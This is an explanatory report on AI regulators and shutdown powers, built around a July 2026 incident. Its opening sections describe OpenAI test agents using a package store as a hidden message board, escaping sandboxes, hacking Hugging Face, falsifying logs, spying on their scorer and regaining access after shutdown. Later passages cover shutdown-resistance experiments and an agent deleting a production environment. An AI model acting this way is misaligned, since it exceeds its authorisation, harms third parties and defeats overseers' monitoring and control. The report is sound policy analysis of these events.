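# Regulatory authorities for AI systems that resist human commands: mandates, powers and comparisons with other high-risk industries

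## What it means for an AI system to resist commands

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as code, online accounts and the internet. Companies give agents instructions, but agents sometimes act outside them. A regulatory authority for such systems would be a public body with legal powers over the companies that build the most capable agents. It could find out how the agents behave, approve or refuse some uses in advance, and order a stop. Governments already have bodies like this for nuclear plants, aircraft, medicines and banks, but most of the proposals for AI are still bills or essays. The legal scholar Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that, as of early October 2026, the US Congress had passed no law on who may halt a running AI system.

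An AI system resists commands whenever it acts against or outside its instructions, including when it tries to evade monitoring or hinder a shutdown. The term does not imply that the system is conscious or malicious.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The event behind much of the 2026 debate began as a routine test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its commercial products. Two models did nearly everything that followed: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an internal research model that OpenAI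 had trained for persistence and for work with other agents.

The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both published on 26 August 2026. METR evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days.

Trouble had started two months earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. The note was in Artifactory, the internal store from which agents fetched software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. OpenAI's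 responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents continued until their traffic made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these episodes as signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

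The new runs involved tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. Some had impossible tasks because the named vulnerability gave no way in. Late on 8 July, one of these agents discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory's cache and that other agents could read the folder names. It posted a request for ideas. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how the test generated its flags. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and they assumed that an automated scorer would search their logs and reject any flag obtained without using the named vulnerability. Hundreds of them spent days working on ways to fool this check, although OpenAI had not set one up and they could have passed by submitting their flags.

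That search led them to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and where the agents looked for clues to how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July it uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers disclose other data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on those servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and in under 13 hours expanded their initial access to one server into administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

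Hugging Face had caught and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and it disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a separate alert about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure set off an internal inquiry. On 20 July, seven days after the lockout and four days after the public notice, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies linked the breach to the agents.

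### Four behaviours

A regulator would treat different kinds of resistance differently. An agent that goes beyond its task needs tighter permissions. If an agent falsifies its logs, the regulator loses the reliable evidence it needs to decide what the agent should be permitted to do. A stop order may fail if the agent can hinder a shutdown. If the agent can copy itself to outside computers, the company that receives the order may no longer be running the only copy.

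Real-world cases of AI systems exceeding their authorised scope are well documented. Besides the Hugging Face case, METR has recorded dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such incidents also happen outside cyber tests. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt the live production environment, and caused a 13-hour outage.

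The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, then had its own incident while running cyber challenges 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI judged one Mythos 5 sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The person, a software maintainer, rejected the agent's code, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), says that all the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

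AISI had disabled some of the models' cyber safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do there. Those runs therefore show how the models behave without explicit limits, whereas OpenAI's agents crossed a limit that had been set for them.

AI agents have also evaded monitoring, so far mostly in tests and on a small scale. At least 96 of the transcripts that METR reviewed, about 7%, contain falsified steps, in which the log shows one command but the computer ran another. In one trial, the log shows an agent telling the computer to print "REAL" and the computer returning "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR found was an obvious small trial of this kind. Where agents gave reasons in their chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts, they were always trying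 to deceive the automated scorer, never a human reader. This is somewhat reassuring, but METR adds that better falsification would be harder to find. One agent did try to deceive humans, using stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description.

OpenAI and METR disagree about how far the falsification reached. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both can be right only if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from those transcripts.

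AI systems are known to have hindered a shutdown only in experiments. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown script and kept working, in some runs even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment that year and found that the behaviour disappeared when they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the task. Conflicting instructions explained their results better than any drive to survive. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade then reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several newer models still interfered in some runs despite plain instructions, at rates that varied widely with the wording.

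The July incident adds little support for a survival drive. In the logs METR quotes, agents responded to Hugging Face revoking their access by waiting or by posting on the message board that the credentials no longer worked. Dozens of messages concern agents volunteering to help the others by taking part in experiments likely to end their own runs. OpenAI's description of its containment work does not mention any agent resisting containment.

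Stopping the agents was still difficult. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. The whole family of research models was reported shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI discovered another version on 29 July and shut that down too. A shutdown can fail because the operator lacks an inventory of its models, even if the system doesn't resist.

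There is no confirmed real-world case of self-copying. In June, before the incident, Bollinger and colleagues judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities an agent would need to escape and acquire its own resources, though the gap was narrowing rapidly. In July, OpenAI's agents showed some of these abilities. They took over a customer's sandbox at Modal, a cloud provider, as a staging post, and planted a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. But the agents issuing those commands ran in OpenAI's own evaluations, and OpenAI's account of the intrusion does not report any copying of model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. OpenAI could still have cut off the source of the commands by halting its own runs, which would not have been enough if a copy of the weights had been running elsewhere.

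### How much control was lost

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues show in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that some writers reserve the term for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both make the risk part of developers' duties, but Carlucci and colleagues think neither defines it fully enough for consistent oversight. Their own definition, for agents at work inside a developer's company, is that people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

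In 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. They grade events by how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. In a deviation, the lowest degree, a system strays but the harm stays limited and people bring the system back. In a bounded loss of control, the harm is serious, and people can end it only at a high cost. In a strict loss of control, people cannot recover.

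On that scale, the Hugging Face incident falls towards the upper end of the deviations. The intrusion lasted about three days, Hugging Face ended it with ordinary security measures, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The incident looks more serious when judged by whether humans can halt a system in time, because nobody at OpenAI could have stopped an attack that nobody there had noticed. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led the company to them came on 19 July.

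The threshold at which a law lets an authority act therefore matters a good deal. An authority could not have acted in July if its powers began only at bounded loss of control, but if it were responsible for every deviation, it would spend its time on cases such as coding agents deleting the wrong folder.

### The sceptical reading

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reads much less into the episode. In Reason magazine's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argued against the act, a bill on emergency shutdowns, and said that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". He was speaking in late July, a month before the detailed reports came out.

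A fair amount of this is consistent with the reports. OpenAI did tell its models to attack software, with the filters off. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its own training had rewarded similar cheating. In its preliminary experiments, running models with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product could reduce their tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to under 1% of the baseline. Fortune (2026) reported that an engineer at Hugging Face had the impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

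It is hard to describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face as doing what they were directed to do. OpenAI's instructions told each agent to use only the named vulnerability and warned that it would fail by any other route. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. A few held back on ethical grounds, and one declined to take part, but of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined. Some abandoned their assigned tasks to gather information for other agents. METR checked the agents' grasp of their limits on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so the exact share that understood them is uncertain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the models' actions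 misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

Thierer's doubt about the remedy is better supported. He thought it very unlikely that a government could use a shutdown power quickly against an intrusion like this. During the attack, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew whose agents to shut down.

### A system that can act on its own supervision

People in every regulated industry sometimes mislead inspectors, but an AI system, unlike a reactor or a jet engine, can itself change its behavior based on what it has read about an inspection. The ExploitGym agents read about their test, inferred how OpenAI would check them, and acted accordingly. To study the checking as it happened, agents near the end of their runs planted scripts that would run when the scorer opened the flag file and send a report to the message board, where agents still working could read it. One script captured the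 beginning of the command that started the scorer.

Perez also argues that agentic AI is new because a sufficiently capable system can act strategically against an interruption, by routing around it or resisting it. Oversight is difficult well before anyone orders a stop, because logs that an agent can alter are weak evidence about that agent, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in the test. METR's investigators faced a version of this problem when they had six days to read over a thousand very long transcripts. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

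## What existing authorities can already do

METR has no legal powers, so its six days inside OpenAI depended on the company's consent. Most public bodies that test advanced AI also need the developer's permission. The clearest exception is the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand access to a developer's models and fine the developer if it refuses.

### The European Union

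The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that companies build into many different products. The European Commission's AI Office supervises their developers. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training material. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of models that carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a wide scale, must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect their models against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

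The Office can start by requesting information under Article 91 of the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the Office wants and set a deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 and ask for the source code to do so. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a company can be fined for ignoring one or for withholding information or access. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

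So far the Commission has publicly used only the first of these tools. It sent its first requests in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Reports that the Commission questioned "more than 30 companies" about rogue agents seem to combine the two sets.

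In October the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents their agents had caused, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in a test. A Commission official told reporters that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

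The Commission's case is probably stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, than for the unreleased research model. For Sol, the Commission can argue that a developer's duties continue after release, including when it runs further tests, whereas for the research model it would have to rely entirely on the escape. The companies could also defend themselves on timing, because the attack ended on 13 July, almost three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission has declined to discuss particular model versions or their availability in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

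Even if the Commission wins that argument, its strongest measures are poorly suited to an incident like July's. Withdrawing or recalling a model cuts off customers in Europe, which would not have stopped OpenAI's test runs. The Commission might try to address such runs by asking for a "mitigation measure", but under Article 93 it must first evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern. That could take far longer than the three days the attack lasted.

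The Act also does not oblige the Commission to do anything after an incident. Developers must report serious incidents, but under Article 93 the Commission "may" ask for measures where they are necessary and appropriate. It may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, and if the developer offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. This flexibility is useful because incidents vary widely in severity, but it means that developers cannot predict what will follow a report and the public has no fixed deadline or minimum response to hold the Commission to. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more broadly that the Act relies on intermittent oversight, which does not equip regulators to intervene in what an agent is doing.

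The Commission is preparing to rely less on what developers tell it. According to etailment, it is building its own secure test environments and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

National authorities supervise most AI products that are not general-purpose models. Spain's government created a dedicated agency for this in 2023, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA). If a Spanish company built an agent on an OpenAI model, AESIA could be responsible for the agent while the AI Office remained responsible for the model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division could delay intervention, because a failure may come from the model, the product built on it or the way a customer uses it.

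AESIA's powers over such an agent would also depend on how it is used. Most of the Act's duties for AI products apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide school admissions, and many agents fall outside that class. One of these high-risk duties, which Perez quotes, is to make a system interruptible by "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

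### The US federal government

The closest American counterpart to the AI Office is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre tests models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026.

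The centre cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release. OpenAI nevertheless delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, though Perez notes that it did so under protest. That same month the Commerce Department had used an export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users, so OpenAI had reason to take a request seriously. Voluntary cooperation can evidently work when the government has other means of pressure. The centre's own current contribution is less certain. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, says that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

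President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as an order to protect government systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. Under its early-access arrangement, the government gets up to 30 days with a covered new model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, such as those who protect critical infrastructure. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

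Officials can use that time to look for dangers, but the order does not let them refuse a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section of the order, although people sometimes misread it as a ban on licensing. It does not prevent Congress from creating a licence, and the Commerce Department still acted against Anthropic ten days later on other grounds.

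The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate such cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* summarises the task force's founding memorandum, which concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. An agent that breaks in without being told to is a harder case for prosecutors, because the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional or knowing access, and a developer in OpenAI's position would deny intending the break-in.

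On 16 October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, addressed that kind of incident directly by publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set for the task or for human oversight. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so the definition excludes that case. The Hugging Face attack appears to fall within the definition. The agencies advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit gaps in their controls, to build ways of terminating agents quickly, and to resume work only after confirming containment. They also recommend notifying the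 government, but companies are not required to do so.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration's response to the summer's incidents relies on companies supervising themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities, set up an internal team to do so, work with independent auditors and have an independent committee oversee the team. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

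Officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December and set dates, according to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. The auditors may start work a month before they have agreed minimum standards to audit against. Each company also writes its own standards, pays its own auditor and has its own board judge the result. The accord could still improve safety, since outside auditors may find problems that staff have missed. But it gives the government no penalty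 to impose if a company drops out or ignores its auditor.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee headed by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) notes. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's proper role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

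Under its charter, the Force is to review how the government learns of breaches and other AI incidents, and to recommend a stronger federal response "under existing authorities". That wording suggests that it is not meant to propose new powers. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, does have enforcement powers through his other job as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can compel companies to produce documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. These are consumer protection powers, so to use them over an escaped AI agent, the commission would have to treat the escape as a consumer protection matter.

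### California and New York

In the United States, state law imposes more enforceable duties on AI developers than federal law does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The largest must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

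It is doubtful whether SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the July attack. The statute counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified logs, and the exemption for tests might not apply because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. It is debatable whether small trials of falsification show such a risk.

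New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Both laws help a state learn about failures that a company might otherwise not disclose. Neither lets officials intervene, and Perez finds that state AI statutes in general impose duties to report, assess or disclose but grant no power to interrupt a system in operation.

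### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers over developers. It tests models when companies give it access and advises ministers on its findings. Existing regulators can act within their own fields. For example, the Information Commissioner can act when a company mishandles personal data. But no regulator has general responsibility for advanced AI. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator in September 2026. The committee can press the government to respond but cannot create the regulator.

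Chinese officials have stronger powers over AI services that the public can use. The country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China and other authorities can inspect a service, demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms, and order a provider to suspend it. The measures mainly address content and data, and they contain no rule on loss of control. They also exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's. A 2025 national framework on AI safety discusses loss of control, but only as guidance.

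The table below lists these powers as of early December 2026. "Block" means preventing a release, and "stop" means halting a system already in operation.

| Body | Legal basis | Can inspect | Can block | Can stop | Can fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (AI Office) | AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Yes, including the model and its source code | No approval before release; can restrict availability in the EU | Can withdraw or recall a model from the EU market; power over internal runs untested | Yes, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
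| Spain's AESIA | AI Act, as a national authority | AI products in its remit, not general-purpose models | Prohibited uses now; high-risk products from December 2027 | Same limits | Yes |
| CAISSI (US) | Voluntary agreements | With the company's consent | No | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Presidential decision | No | No | No | No |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Voluntary accord | As agreed with the company | No | No | No |
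| California | SB 53 | Receives reports | No | No | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Receives reports | No | No | Yes |
| UK AISI | No statutory powers | With the company's consent | No | No | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 2023 measures on generative AI | Yes, for public services | Yes, where registration is required | Can order a public service suspended | Yes, under related laws |

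## The proposed bodies and the case for and against a new one

The American and British centres that test AI models cannot order a developer to halt a running system. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed giving that power to a new cabinet department, an independent commission, an existing department or a state government. Others would rely mainly on the courts, which can make a developer pay for harm after it happens.

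### Early proposals

The economist Anton Korinek made a detailed proposal in late 2021, in Brookings' *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. His main example was the system Facebook used to choose posts for its users, which was very good at predicting what they would engage with. But according to the whistleblower Frances Haugen, the company kept putting engagement first even though its own research had linked Instagram to mental health problems among teenage girls.

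Korinek used the case to distinguish two problems. Direct control is the technical problem of getting a system to do what its operator wants. Social control is the problem of making sure a system respects society's norms, including when it does exactly what its operator wants. Facebook's feed was mostly a failure of social control. A Microsoft chatbot's offensive tweets were a failure of direct control, because Microsoft did not want the chatbot to post them.

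Korinek proposed a federal AI Control Council to work on both direct and social control. For direct control, it would mainly fund research, because companies have too little incentive to pay for work that benefits everyone. For social control, it would decide which advanced systems to oversee, require companies to assess their effects, run its own audits and experiments, and act on the risks it found. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI lost direct control of its agents, but the harm was to another company, so a council would have needed its regulatory powers for a problem that Korinek mostly assigned to researchers.

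In a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI urged Congress to create an agency that would license the training of models above a set amount of computing power. This proposal went further than Korinek's council, which would assess systems and curb the risks it found, because the agency could refuse permission before a developer trained a model.

### A new department or commission

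The most drastic current proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate). Senator Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to enforce this. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the agency would monitor the most capable models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as "subverting shutdown commands" or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. People who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

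The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency was running and had set clear rules. Companies normally carry on while a new regulator is being set up, but here any delay would cost them money, so they would have a strong reason to want the agency working quickly. Opponents of AI development would have the opposite incentive, and could prolong the pause by holding up the agency's budget or the appointment of its head.

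A separate House bill, H.R. 9323, would establish a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. Its sponsor introduced it on 15 June 2026. The American Institute of Physics's record of the bill, *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, prefers a commission. His two models in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has several members and a chair, and the Environmental Protection Agency, which has a single head. He leans towards five members, because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. He would also like the commission to be independent of the president, though he doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow it.

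Sunstein is confident about most of the powers. The commission should be able to investigate, require regular reports from AI companies, make binding rules and impose fines. It should have explicit authority to issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, and courts should "probably" be able to review those orders. The commission might also have to publish a report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation and weigh costs against benefits when it makes rules.

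Sunstein is unsure whether the commission should license AI companies or whether they should fund it. Licensing would require a developer to first persuade officials that its model is safe enough, whereas without it officials must find a danger before they can intervene. Sunstein calls his whole list preliminary and tentative, so it is best read as a set of options for legislators.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also called for a nuclear-style agency. The campaign group ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence and a regulator that can license AI development.

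### New powers for an existing department

Two House bills would instead use existing departments. Their sponsors introduced both on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the sponsors did not draft it in response. It would require large commercial AI providers to report certain incidents within 15 days and to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict or shut down the system, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Officials could also demand documents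 and testimony, and would check on-site or remotely that the company had obeyed. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

The second bill, Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act*, a page on PolicyRisk's legislative tracking site. The bill defines such a risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Licensed private organisations would check developers' safety work.

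Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could act only after finding that an incident had occurred, but the incident would not have to be a catastrophe. An AI system's sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction would qualify, unless it happened in a structured test. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could act before any incident, but only if they expected harm on a very large scale. The July attack would have been hard to fit under either bill, because it came out of a test and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion.

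Other senators have chosen different departments. Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would put mandatory testing of advanced models under the Department of Energy. Noncompliance would bring fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which describes the bill. Mark Warner, a Democrat, would have the National Security Agency do the testing. The Energy Department runs national laboratories with powerful computers, and the NSA has expertise in hacking. But the NSA does most of its work in secret, so the public would find it harder to judge whether a model had passed a demanding test.

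### California's plan

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 that gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI laws. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order revived an idea he had rejected in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down fully.

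Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with a panel of four experts and the Office of Emergency Services, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. News outlets have generally credited it to the panel. State officials could order a developer to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

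The report covers much more than emergencies. According to the California news organisation CalMatters, it recommends that the state set safety standards, license the auditors who test models, and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and show that they can shut their models down. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work.

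None of this is binding without legislation. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted bills and wanted the legislature to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office, as Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly in January, so the proposal is likely to survive even if the legislature misses the deadline.

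An earlier California proposal was closer to Sunstein's design. In January, the *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) from the California Legislative Analyst's Office assessed a proposed ballot measure that would create an independent California AI Safety Commission to regulate the largest AI companies.

Interest in new powers extends beyond the United States. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It lists ten gaps in British law, including access to models and the power to stop them.

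The table gives the main American proposals and the latest recorded status of each.

| Proposal | Who would hold the powers | Main powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | New cabinet-level agency | Enforce a ban, review models, supervise removal of dangerous capabilities | Announced 3 September 2026 |
| Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission | New commission | Rules, reports, fines, emergency orders; licensing undecided | Essay of 11 September 2026 |
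| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security | Require shutdown capability; order a stop after an incident | In committee, late August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce | Suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee, early September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy | Mandatory testing of advanced models | Referred to committee, 29 September 2025 |
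| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | California state officials | Standards, licensed auditors, emergency shutdown | Bills drafted by 23 November 2026 |

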